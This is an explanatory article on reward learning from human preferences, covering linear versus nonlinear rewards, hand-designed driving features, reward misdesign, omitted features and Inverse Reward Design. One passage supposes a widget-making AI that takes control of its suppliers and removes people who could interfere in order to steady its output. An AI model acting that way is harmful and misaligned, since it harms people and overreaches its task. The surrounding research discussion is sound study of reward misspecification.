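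### Shots at the edge

A figure in the paper shows the targets from above with the robot's reachable area shaded, and the shots that maximize a linear reward always land near the corners of this area. If the robot can combine any speed in its range with any angle in its range, the feasible set is a rectangle whose corners are the slowest and fastest shots at the leftmost and rightmost angles. No weights make a target in the middle the best one, so asking the user more questions wouldn't help.

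The figure also shows that the linear method explores only the boundary when choosing questions. Suppose that speed ranges from 0 to 10 and its weight is either 0.2 or −0.2. If the user compares speeds of 4 and 6, then under the Bradley–Terry model they pick the faster shot 60% of the time if the weight is positive and 40% if it is negative. If they compare 0 and 10, those probabilities become 88% and 12%, so the answer is much better evidence about the weight. The linear method therefore tends to choose questions about shots that are far apart.

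If a user's favorite speed is 5, speeds of 0 and 10 are both bad, and the user's choice between them doesn't show that 5 is better. The linear method therefore tends to leave out the questions that could show its assumption is wrong.

This makes the methods harder to compare, because the linear method and the best Gaussian process method learned from different answers. Fitting both kinds of reward to the same answers would show how much of the accuracy gap comes from the form of the reward alone. However, better questions could not have fixed the linear method's final shots for users who preferred a target in the middle.

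### Simulations with a known true reward

Biyik and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true reward. In Driver, a car reacts to another car cutting in front of it. The task has four features, including the car's speed and its distance from the other car. In Tosser, a robot hits a falling capsule toward baskets, and the features are how far the capsule travels horizontally and how many times it flips. A simulated user answered up to 200 questions, with some random error.

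The true reward was either linear or a polynomial of degree two. The researchers drew the coefficients at random, so a polynomial reward could peak at a middle value, as 6x − x² does at x = 3, but it didn't have to. When the true reward was a polynomial, the Gaussian process learned it better than the linear model, whose accuracy varied widely between runs depending on how well a linear function could approximate the true reward. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it in both tasks.

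On these tasks, dropping the linear assumption meant asking some extra questions at worst. The disadvantage was larger in a third simulation, which Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) added in the journal version of the study, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*. It used Swimmer, a three-link robot that moves across a plane. The features were ten averages of raw quantities, such as joint angles, speeds and torques, rather than hand-designed ones. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process was still behind the linear model after 200 questions, although it was improving. The researchers attribute the lag to the larger number of features.

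A linear model needs only one more weight for each additional feature. But a Gaussian process has to learn about each region of the feature space from answers about nearby behaviors, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of features. If each feature is split into ten intervals, two features give 100 regions, and ten features give 10 billion.

The Gaussian process also makes choosing questions slow. Finding the most informative question took more than 80 seconds on average, even though the algorithm considered only 1,000 precomputed trajectories. A faster variant, which always included the behavior that currently looked best as one of the two options, took about 0.12 seconds per question. In Driver, the variant found good behavior sooner, but the slower method did better with enough questions.

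### How far the mini-golf result reaches

The study involved ten young people, one task and two features, and the users made up their own scores for the targets. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a preference peaks in the middle of the range, but not how often people have such preferences. A linear reward can't make a middle target the single best choice for any user, but the size of the effect depends on the sample. If every user had preferred a target near a corner, the linear method might have done well.

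The result also depends on the choice of features. Biyik and colleagues note that a linear reward could work for this task if the features were the distances to each target. With a weight of −1 on the distance to one target and zero on the others, hitting that target is the best outcome, even if it is in the middle. But this takes eight features instead of two, and the designer has to know where the targets are, information the robot in the study did not have.

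The Gaussian process also needs someone to choose its features, in this case speed and angle. The researchers say that using the whole trajectory as the input is often unrealistic because it has too many dimensions.

### Later studies with people

Few later studies with people directly compare linear and nonlinear rewards. One exception is the driving study by Katz and colleagues, which added learned features to hand-coded ones. Another is *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), which models how reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference, combine their scores on separate criteria into an overall rating. Its method can range from an exact weighted sum to a flexible function. Of the settings tried, the exact weighted sum had the largest error on held-out reviews.

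That result is evidence against weighted sums because the effect of raising one score on the reviewers' overall rating depended substantially on the other scores. But the flexible function can't represent a preference for a middle value either, because it still assumes that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating.

Some studies can't test the linear assumption because they build it into the task. *CRED* (2026), which tests a way of choosing questions for robot learning, gave participants instructions that defined the true reward as a linear function of the features. It then measured how closely the learned rewards matched that function.

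Research on exoskeletons, wearable robots that help people walk, has used more flexible models. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) used a Gaussian process to map three people's preferences over step length, step duration and two kinds of pelvis movement. All three strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis movement, but they disagreed about step length and duration. The study had no linear model for comparison.

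In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 people adjusted four timing settings until they were satisfied. For three of the settings, the average preference was in the center of the range they explored. This is consistent with a preference for middle values, but the participants chose which values to explore, and an average can be central even if individual preferences are not.

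In *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots*, Chappuis, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024) fitted a linear reward over the amplitude, frequency and stiffness of a four-legged robot's handshake, using ten comparisons from each of 25 people. Nineteen people were happy with their personalized handshake, five were neutral and one was displeased.

A linear reward over raw quantities would not select the personalized settings from the full range, even though this result at first seems to suggest that such a reward can work well. The amplitude could be anywhere from 1 to 10 centimeters, and the personalized amplitudes averaged 4.9 with a standard deviation of 1.15. If every user had received one extreme or the other, the same average would imply a standard deviation of about 4.5. The frequencies and stiffnesses were similarly moderate.

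Chappuis and colleagues then asked each person to compare the personalized handshake with six altered versions, each with one of the three settings raised or lowered. If people's preferences were linear, changing a setting in one direction would improve the handshake and changing it in the other would make it worse, so the personalized version should win about half the time. It won 71.5% of the time, which suggests that many of these people preferred a moderate handshake. Familiarity may account for part of the result, since they had just tried and rated the personalized version.

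## Driving rewards with a preferred value built into the features

People often prefer a middle value in driving, as they do with handshakes, since a car can be too slow or too fast, and too far left or right. Researchers have still used linear rewards to get sensible driving from simulated cars. This works because designers choose features that are highest at a value they consider good, rather than using raw speed and position.

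### Linear in the feature but not in the speed

Suppose a car can drive at any speed v from 0 to 2, and the designer thinks 1 is right. A reward that is linear in v can't single out that speed, so the designer uses the feature −(v − 1)², which is 0 at a speed of 1 and falls to −1 at both ends of the range. With a weight of w, the reward is −w(v − 1)², which is linear in the feature but not in the speed. For any positive w, the best speed is 1.

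The corner theorem still applies. The car can reach any feature value from −1 to 0, and maximizing the reward pushes the feature to 0. That value corresponds to a moderate speed because the designer defined the feature that way.

The weight determines how readily the car gives up its preferred speed for something else. If we add a fuel penalty of 0.2 points per unit of speed, the reward becomes −w(v − 1)² − 0.2v, which is highest at v = 1 − 0.1/w. With w = 1 the best speed is 0.9, and with w = 2 it is 0.95. Without the fuel penalty, the best speed is 1 whatever the weight, so a passenger who would rather travel at 0.8 can't get that by adjusting w. The preferred speed of 1 is built into the feature, so an algorithm that learns only weights can't correct it.

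Designers can also let the weights set the preferred value. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes a robot that puts a banana on a shelf. Its speed y ranges from 0 to 1, and the reward has two speed features, y and y(1 − y). With weights a and b, the speed contributes ay + by(1 − y) to the reward. If b is positive and a lies between −b and b, this is highest at y = ½ + a/(2b). With b = 1, setting a to −0.5, 0 or 0.5 gives a preferred speed of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Plotted against each other, the two features form an arch. Every point on the arch is a corner, so each speed is best under some weights.

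This flexibility requires learning more weights. The banana robot had 13 features, including pairs of this kind for its speed, its grip on the banana, and the height and width at which it placed the banana on the shelf. Another feature was highest when the grip value equaled the width value, because no weights on separate features for grip and width could express a preference for matching them. For choices with no natural order, designers can use one feature per option. An extended driving task in the same thesis has ten features, three of which record whether the car ends in the left, middle or right lane, so the weights can favor the middle lane over the other two.

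### Four features for a simulated car

In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues tested preference learning on a driving problem that several later studies reused. A computer-controlled car shares a three-lane road with another car. In Katz and colleagues' version, the other car starts in the right lane and always moves to the middle one. The reward for the computer-controlled car has four hand-coded features, each summed over the trajectory.

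| Feature | Formula | Highest when the car is |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane | exp(−30d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane center | in the center of any lane |
| Keeping speed | −(v − 1)² | at speed 1 |
| Heading | sin θ, where 90° points along the road | facing straight ahead |
| Collision avoidance | −exp(−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)), where Δx and Δy are the distances across and along the road to the other car | far from the other car |

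The lane formula in the table comes from Bıyık's description of the same simulator. Katz and colleagues print it without the minus sign, which is almost certainly a misprint. They write that they designed the features so that higher values are better, but the feature as printed is lowest in the center of a lane and keeps rising as the car leaves the road.

They also restricted the weights to zero or above. Bıyık lists the speed feature as (v − 1)², without a minus sign, so sensible driving requires a negative weight. With a positive weight, the car would score best by staying as far from the target speed as possible. Building a preferred value into a feature therefore works only if the weight has the right sign.

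Katz and colleagues describe a speed of 1 as the car's maximum, so their car can't exceed the target, and its speed feature rises all the way from standstill to full speed. The curve still matters because each increase in speed adds less than the one before. Speeding up from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.19 to the feature, while speeding up from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.01. Near full speed, the car can therefore slow down a little to improve another feature while barely lowering its speed feature. If the feature were raw speed, each reduction of 0.1 would lower it by the same amount.

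The other formulas also contain judgments. The heading feature deducts only 0.015 points when a car points 10° off course, 1 point when it faces sideways, and 2 when it faces backward. The lane feature treats all three lanes alike, so no weight on it can create a preference for the left lane.

The collision feature measures how close the two cars are, not whether they collide. The lane centers are 0.17 units apart, so the feature is about −0.82 when the cars drive side by side in neighboring lanes, compared with −1 when they are in exactly the same place. It therefore penalizes passing another car at close range nearly as much per moment as driving through it. To distinguish sharply between a near miss and a crash, a designer would need a different feature.

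Some driving rewards have no target speed. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used seven features, including one that increases with the car's speed and one that discourages reversing. If the speed feature has a positive weight, only the other features and the car's physical limits can keep the car from driving ever faster.

### Fifteen drivers and one way of driving

Katz and colleagues asked whether the four hand-coded features were enough to capture how individual people want a car to drive. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions about which of two trajectories they preferred, then a standard set of 75 test questions.

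For each driver, the researchers first learned weights for the four features. They then added the output of a small neural network as a fifth feature and trained the network on that driver's first 70 answers. They trained 40 networks per driver, used the other 30 answers to pick the best five, and averaged those five networks' accuracy on the test questions.

The added feature improved accuracy by 2 to 21 percent for every driver except user 3. The four hand-coded features had already predicted user 3's answers better than any other driver's, which left the least room for improvement. In general, the gains were larger for drivers whose answers those four features predicted less well.

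The network's inputs were the car's position across the road, its distance from the other car, its heading and its speed. The hand-coded features use nearly the same quantities, so most of the gain probably came from the shape of the new feature rather than from new information. Some of it may have come from readjusting the weights on the four original features during training.

The learned features show where the hand-coded features had the wrong shape. For user 1, the new feature peaked sharply at straight ahead and fell quickly to its minimum on either side, whereas the hand-coded heading feature declines gently. The new feature was also highest just to the left of the other car, a position the hand-coded features don't single out. Katz and colleagues interpret this as a wish to keep up with traffic.

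At first, the network received only the distance between the cars, so user 1's feature had the same value in front of the other car as behind it. When the researchers added an input based on the gap along the road and the difference in speed, the feature reflected user 1's preference for being ahead. Even a neural network can capture a preference only if its inputs distinguish the situations involved. The effect of the extra input varied between users.

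The researchers also picked the highest-scoring of 10,000 trajectories for each driver. With hand-coded features alone, the winning trajectories were almost identical for everyone except user 13, whose car started by moving backward. With the fifth feature added, the trajectories varied between drivers. All of them stayed on the road and avoided collisions except the one for user 3, for whom training had failed.

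The trajectories are probably nearly identical because the four features seldom conflict. A car can often stay in its lane, drive at speed 1, point straight ahead and keep away from the other car at the same time. When one trajectory is best on every feature, differences between people's weights don't matter. In a task with harder trade-offs, the same differences could have produced very different driving.

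User 13 chose many trajectories in which the car moved backward. Reversing lowers the speed feature and doesn't by itself improve the lane or heading features. With no negative weights, it can raise the reward only by increasing the distance from the other car. The algorithm presumably fit these choices by putting a large weight on collision avoidance, whatever user 13's real reason for them was.

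Similar results across people could also mean that people really do agree. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* explains the similar learned weights in the 2018 driving study, where 10 people each answered 150 questions, by saying that the task mainly models natural driving. A later version, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), mentions that the researchers had told users to aim for safe and efficient driving, which would have made their answers more alike. The results of Katz and colleagues suggest that agreement is only part of the explanation. Their learned features predicted answers that the networks had not been trained on, so at least some of the differences between drivers were real.

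*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) considers what could happen if a robot relies on a learned reward that has the wrong form. If a person's true reward is not a weighted sum of the hand-coded features, or if the designers missed a feature, the robot may never learn the true reward, even with more data. This matters for safety because an autonomous car can use such a reward to predict what a human driver will do.

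Suppose the learned reward is within δ of the true one for every trajectory. The person may then take any action whose learned reward is within 2δ of the best, because the learned reward may be δ too low for that action and δ too high for the predicted best one. Sadigh searched these actions for the ones most dangerous to the autonomous car. At a simulated intersection, a δ of 0.025 was enough to make the car's plan unsafe, while a lane change remained safe up to 0.11. Sadigh estimated a δ of 0.1 from one person's answers to 100 comparisons, an error at which the car's plan was unsafe at the intersection but still safe for the lane change.

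### Questions about crashing and reversing

Katz and colleagues show a question that an earlier method generated for this simulator. In the first option, the car repeatedly crashes into the other car. In the second, it drives off the road and then backs up until it is level with its starting point. Like the mini-golf robot, the method chooses questions by expected information gain. It searches over everything the car can physically do, and its objective does not favor realistic driving.

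The answer would help show whether collision avoidance or staying in lane has the larger weight. As with the mini-golf shots, an answer is more informative when the options are very different, so the search leads to behavior at the edges of the feasible set.

The method comes from *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), which warns that a robot may ask very difficult questions if it considers only its own uncertainty. Information gain is meant to avoid this. But the model treats a question as easy whenever the two options have very different rewards. Crashing repeatedly and reversing off the road can have very different rewards, even though a real driver may be unsure which is worse.

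People sometimes answer such questions in surprising ways. In the 2018 study with 10 users, one person preferred collisions to leaving the road. Another regarded some collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable to keep up speed. The learned weights for these two people were also more uncertain than the others'. If a car can avoid both collisions and leaving the road, it may drive well under either person's weights, and the unusual preference would matter only when the car had to choose between the two.

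For their own study, Katz and colleagues instead chose each question by looking for two sets of weights that were far apart but both plausible given the answers so far. They then showed the driver the best trajectory they could find for each set. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* took a similar approach, with 7,000 questions built from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations. It discarded candidate rewards that gave the car an incentive to crash, so the questions already reflected some of the researchers' judgment about good driving.

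These questions look more natural, but each option at least approximately maximizes a weighted sum of the existing features, so people compare only the kinds of driving that such rewards already favor. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their questions depended entirely on the hand-coded features, and that they trained the new feature only after collecting all the answers. Someone who liked a kind of driving that rewards over the four features rarely produce would have had few chances to show it.

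### Rewards that researchers wrote by hand

In other work on autonomous driving, researchers set the weights themselves. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in depth. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and related settings, so they usually had to write to the researchers for missing details.

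In one of their examples, a feature is linear in a physical quantity but people's preferences are not. A natural measure of progress is the fraction of the route completed. Suppose one taxi always stops exactly halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average one half, so they earn the same average reward if the reward is linear in progress. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that sometimes cancels. They suspect that a drop-off point is generally worst when it is far from both the start and the destination. A better feature would therefore be low in the middle of the route and higher at both ends.

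Other preferences depend on combinations of outcomes. Knox and colleagues give the example of defining success as reaching the destination without a collision. A weighted sum has separate terms for arriving and for avoiding collisions. If a car arrives on half its trips and avoids collisions on half its trips, it gets the same average score whether it does both on the same trips or on different ones. In the first case half its trips succeed, and in the second none do. A designer can fix this by making success a feature.

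Features with a built-in preferred value can also discourage safe driving. Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded particular ways of driving as well as outcomes, a practice called reward shaping. The rewarded behaviors included staying near the center of the lane, steering straight, keeping away from other vehicles and not changing lanes. These are usually good habits, and rewarding them can speed up learning. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

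One team observed this effect in a racing game. Its cars did not take the best line around the track, in part because the reward encouraged them to stay in the center. The feature produced moderate behavior, as intended, but good racing drivers use the whole width of the track. The lane and heading features in Katz and colleagues' simulator carry a similar risk because they describe how to drive rather than what the trip should achieve.

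A fixed preferred value is also hard to choose when the right value changes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road. A target speed that suits a dry highway is too fast for an icy street. The designer can make the target depend on the conditions, but then has to decide in advance which conditions to include.

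### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues also compared a trajectory in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They assume that any reasonable group of people would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain crash. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, and the crash scored higher under seven of those nine.

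Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometer and loses 4 points for a crash. If it crashes halfway through a 10-kilometer trip, it scores 5 − 4 = 1, while a parked car scores 0. If the penalty is raised to 100, the same trip scores −95, so parking scores higher. But a car that crashes once every 200 kilometers would still earn 200 points for each 100 it loses, so driving would score higher than parking. The break-even distance between crashes is the penalty divided by the reward per kilometer, which here is 100 kilometers.

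Knox and colleagues calculated a break-even distance for each of the nine rewards and compared it with estimates for human drivers. Under the strictest reward, a car could break even while crashing 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine was for the racing game, and the researchers say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

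The low penalties were meant to keep a beginner car driving long enough to improve. In the invented reward, each extra kilometer adds to the car's expected total only if it crashes less often than the break-even rate. The best choice is therefore either to drive as much as possible or not to drive at all. A beginner crashes often, so with a realistic penalty it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the car improves.

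They also suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent exchange rates between, say, minutes and collisions. Some of the figures already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life when weighing small reductions in the risk of death. Using money helps designers set the weights but not the shapes of the features. If the designer priced progress by the kilometer, the taxi that stops halfway would still get half the money for each trip.

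### Tuning until the driving looks right

Despite these flaws, Knox and colleagues did not see any blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving research, such as a car circling endlessly to collect points for progress. They suggest trial and error is the reason. All eight research teams that told them how they had arrived at their rewards had started with a linear reward, trained a car, and then changed the weights or features until they were satisfied with the driving.

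This makes the published record weak evidence that linear rewards are safe. If a car had driven in circles, its designers would have noticed and changed the reward, so readers would see only the repaired version. The repair may also work only under the test conditions. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final car for longer than the cars they used for tuning, so the final car may optimize the reward harder than any car the designers watched.

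Tuning also depends on what designers check. Knox and colleagues describe a hypothetical reward that includes progress toward the destination but not the passengers' experience. A car trained on it may accelerate hard and abruptly, and a designer who checks only for collisions and arrival times would have no reason to change the reward.

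## What happens to features the reward leaves out

A driving reward that ignores the passengers' comfort is one case of a general problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, described it on the website Edge, in a reply to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). The philosopher Neth quotes the passage in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Russell wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values," and that the solution may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

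Russell's statement also applies to nonlinear objectives. It often holds, but not always, because the outcome depends on how the omitted feature affects the rewarded ones.

### Sacrificed, carried along or drifting

Let z be the value of an omitted feature, and let h(z) be the highest proxy score the agent can get at that value. An agent that maximizes the proxy score will choose a z at which h is highest.

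The delivery robot divides 10 units of effort among speed, tidiness and quiet. Its reward gives 3 points per unit of speed and 2 per unit of tidiness, but leaves out quiet. If the robot spends z units on quiet, it does best by spending the rest on speed, so the highest reward it can get is h(z) = 3(10 − z) = 30 − 3z. Each unit spent on quiet lowers the reward by 3 points because that effort could have gone to speed, so the robot makes no effort to be quiet.

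Now suppose the robot delivers hot meals, and their warmth on arrival, m, is always half the robot's speed. Warmth isn't in the reward either. To deliver a meal at warmth m, the robot has to put 2m units into speed and can put the rest into tidiness. Its best score is then h(m) = 3 × 2m + 2(10 − 2m) = 20 + 2m, which is highest at the greatest possible warmth, 5, because warmth rises with speed and speed adds more reward per unit than tidiness.

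Finally, suppose the robot drives down a wide corridor and can stay anywhere between 0 and 1 meter from the wall without using more effort. Its best score is 30 at every distance, so the reward doesn't determine the distance, and the distance drifts.

The same test works on the constraints directly. We can write a limit on the agent as c ≤ 0. For the robot's effort limit, c = x + y + z − 10. The derivative ∂c/∂z is the rate at which c changes when z rises and the other features stay the same.

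| Raising the omitted feature | Derivative | Best proxy score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| tightens the limit on rewarded features | ∂c/∂z > 0 | falls | sacrificed: goes to its minimum |
| loosens the limit | ∂c/∂z < 0 | rises | carried along: goes to its maximum |
| leaves the limit alone | ∂c/∂z = 0 | stays the same | drifts |

For quiet to go to zero, the effort limit also has to constrain the score. If the designer caps speed at 6 and tidiness at 2, the robot reaches its highest score, 22, with 2 units of effort left over. It can put anywhere from 0 to 2 units into quiet without lowering its score, so the reward leaves quiet undetermined within that range instead of forcing it to zero.

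A feature the reward leaves out can also help up to a point and then hurt. A robot can drive faster if it spends some time charging its battery, but too much charging leaves no time for driving. A reward for speed is therefore highest at a moderate amount of charging, even though it doesn't include charging. That amount is the best one for speed, and may not be the one people would choose.

Optimizing a rewarded feature can also change a feature the reward leaves out, but not necessarily in the direction people want. If a faster robot is noisier, for example, rewarding speed also increases noise.

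Neth discusses a theorem under which every feature the reward omits falls to its minimum. The theorem assumes that increasing any feature always uses more resources, so it covers only features that compete for them. His example is a university department that maximizes its publication count. Significance and originality take time that could go into further papers, so the department submits many variations of the same paper to journals.

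### Omission without linearity

Optimizing a nonlinear reward can sacrifice an omitted feature too. If the delivery robot's proxy were √x + √y, with x for speed and y for tidiness, the robot would divide its effort evenly between the two but still put none into quiet, because diminishing returns encourage balance only among the features in the reward.

A curved feasible set doesn't prevent the sacrifice either. The robot that could reach any point with x² + y² ≤ 100 was both fast and fairly tidy when its reward included both features. Without tidiness in the reward, the best point moves to (10, 0), where tidiness is zero.

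The curve does help if the robot stops slightly short of the maximum. At 99% of the highest score, it could still have a tidiness of 1.4. On the delivery robot's flat-sided set, 99% of the highest score allows at most 0.1 units of quiet.

### Where a drifting feature ends up

The search method can determine the value of a drifting feature. If the delivery robot improves its behavior in small steps that each raise the reward, its distance from the wall will stay at its starting value, because no change in distance raises the reward. If training adds random steps of 1 centimeter, the distance will typically wander about a meter in 10,000 steps, which is the whole width available. The simplex method returns a corner of the feasible region, so it would put the robot against the wall or a full meter away.

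The If Anyone Builds It piece *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* cites Russell's statement alongside the fundamental theorem of linear programming (the corner theorem). But for a feature that drifts, every moderate value earns the same reward as the extremes, so the theorem doesn't show that the feature will end up at one.

A tiny advantage is enough to break the tie between values of a feature the reward leaves out. If driving closer to the wall saved a thousandth of a point per meter, an agent that found the true maximum would drive as close to it as possible. An agent that searched only roughly could still settle on any distance.

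Another exception might be an agent with a moderate goal. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies to Russell with the example of an AI that makes widgets. An AI that maximizes production has reason to take over the industry, and eventually the world. One that only has to make 15 widgets can do so by running the factory efficiently, so it seems to have little reason to disturb anything else.

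But suppose its reward is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, and production varies by chance. The expected reward is then

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)².

A factory that averages exactly 15 widgets with a variance of 4 scores −4, so the AI can still raise its score by making production steadier. It might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers or remove people who could interfere. None of these actions is a feature in the reward, but they raise it by reducing variance. The target-speed feature in driving rewards has the same form, although a simulated car has far fewer ways to control its surroundings.

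### Lava on the test map

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Russell and colleagues, 2017) studies a case in which the designer leaves something out of the reward because she didn't anticipate it. In the simulation, a robot crosses a grid to reach a target. Its imaginary designer expects only dirt and grass, and tests it on maps that are 70% dirt and 30% grass. She writes a linear reward that favors short routes, and dirt over grass. The robot then has to cross new maps that are 5% lava.

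The reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that maximizes it drives through lava when that is the shortest route, because a safer detour would take more steps. If a safe route scores equally well, which route the robot takes is a matter of chance.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, to be read in light of the maps she had in mind. They assumed that a designer whose true weights are w will choose the proxy weights w̃ with probability proportional to

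e^(β w·φ̃),

where φ̃ holds the average feature totals that the proxy produces on the training maps, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The training maps contain no lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero. Whatever the true weight on lava is, it gets multiplied by zero, and the designer's choice of proxy provides no evidence about it.

A robot can account for uncertainty about the weight on lava and still enter the lava. Suppose the weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes its expected reward behaves as if lava didn't matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw several sets of plausible weights and assume the worst of them at each step. A lava cell then counts as −10, so the robot takes the detour.

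The worst case also depends on what the robot compares a route with, because the zero point of a feature is arbitrary. Of the reference points the researchers tried, the average behavior on the training maps worked best.

The robot entered lava less often with this method than when it optimized the reward as written. The method also helped in a version with two sensors that agreed on the training maps but not on the new ones, where one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The robot headed for a target that both sensors classified as the target.

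Those versions gave the robot a ready-made feature for lava. In a harder version, it had only 50 raw measurements of each cell, and the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The method still kept the robot away from lava, because lava's measurements were unlike any in the examples. Both the cautious robot and the literal one did worse when a classifier first labeled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which led the literal robot astray. The cautious robot did worse because the labels are not a linear function of the raw measurements, so it had to find a weighted sum of the measurements that matched the behavior on the training maps, as well as work out how uncertain those weights were.

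Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot this cautious, which avoids everything unfamiliar, will also avoid a giant pot of gold. The method also depends on the reward being linear in the features. If the only features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's color, probably no weighted sum of them would represent the true reward well. The researchers expected progress to come mainly from having the robot ask the designer follow-up questions. An earlier contribution to Edge outlined a similar idea on a larger scale, in which risk-averse machines with very broad assumptions about human values consult people at length before any serious action.

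*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) added such questions, in which the designer compares candidate rewards, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combined questions with cautious planning. In 2026, researchers at MIT used questions about uncertain weights in robots that learn from demonstrations.

### Weights that demonstrations leave open

A feature can be on the designer's list and still have little or no influence on a learned reward. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person guiding a robot arm as it carries coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and pays little attention to a nearby laptop, so the arm passes close to the laptop in some demonstrations and not in others. The robot can't tell from these demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just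 busy with the cup.

In their model, the probability of a demonstration ξ is proportional to

e^(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(ξ)),

where βᵢ is how much attention the person pays to feature i. If βᵢ is zero, the weight wᵢ drops out, and every value of it fits the data equally well. On the lava-free maps, the feature total was zero; here the attention is zero. Merker and colleagues call such a feature underspecified.

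A learning algorithm still has to return some weight for the laptop. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how an algorithm's built-in biases select among the rewards that fit the data. An algorithm biased toward rewards with few nonzero weights will tend to give the laptop a weight of zero, as if the designer had left it out. This works well if the true reward is also likely to have few nonzero weights, but not if people care about the laptop.

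Merker and colleagues detect underspecified features by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Features that the person neglects vary more than those the person controls carefully. How much variation indicates neglect depends on the feature and the task, so the researchers simulated demonstrators who attended to each possible combination of features and recorded the typical spread in each case. A language model first removes features that it classifies as irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then picks the combination of neglected features that best explains the spread it observes.

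Ignoring a feature doesn't always lead to bad behavior. When simulated demonstrators ignored the height above the table, the learned reward performed well from the start. Merker and colleagues suggest that attending to the other three features happened to produce good heights too.

At this stage, the robot named the neglected feature and asked for more demonstrations. Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The learned reward improved slightly when the robot named the feature and got slightly worse when it gave no guidance or only showed its current behavior. Much of the benefit came from knowing what each person had attended to. When the researchers assumed in all three conditions that people had focused on the right feature, the differences were no longer significant.

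### The October 2026 study: asking about what was missed

Asking for more demonstrations makes more work for a person who has already struggled to show everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues instead used preference learning, so people only had to choose one trajectory from each pair.

The usual method starts with weights estimated from the demonstrations, then chooses the questions that should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. But the estimates can be misleading for neglected features, and the first few questions then have to correct the error. Before choosing questions, the new method keeps the estimates for features that the person demonstrated well, discards those for neglected features so that any weight is equally plausible, and moves those for irrelevant features toward zero. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected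 features, so the most informative questions are about them.

The robot can also tell the person what it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and ask them to focus on that when comparing the trajectories.

Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, which made 20 combinations across both scenes. The researchers then calculated the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest.

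On average, the edited starting point beat the usual method by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had left out both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Pulling only the irrelevant weights toward zero gave a smaller improvement, which suggests much of the gain came from discarding misleading estimates.

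Telling the simulated person what to focus on had mixed results. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. A person who considers only the laptop reveals nothing about how much it matters compared with spilling the coffee. The method also limits the length of the weight vector to 1. If the laptop's weight grows to 0.8, the vector of the other weights can have a length of at most 0.6, even though the person's answers gave no evidence that those features matter less.

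In a study with 12 people, both the edited starting point and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions. Each helped by a similar amount, and the two together worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. However, participants did not clearly prefer having the explanations. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

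The study tested the questions but not whether the robot could detect neglected features. A simulated demonstrator supplied the demonstrations instead of the participants, and the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, the robot had to work out the list itself, and it sometimes wrongly listed a feature as neglected when the demonstrations had covered it well. It then discarded a good estimate and started out worse.

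### A knife, a stove and a cat

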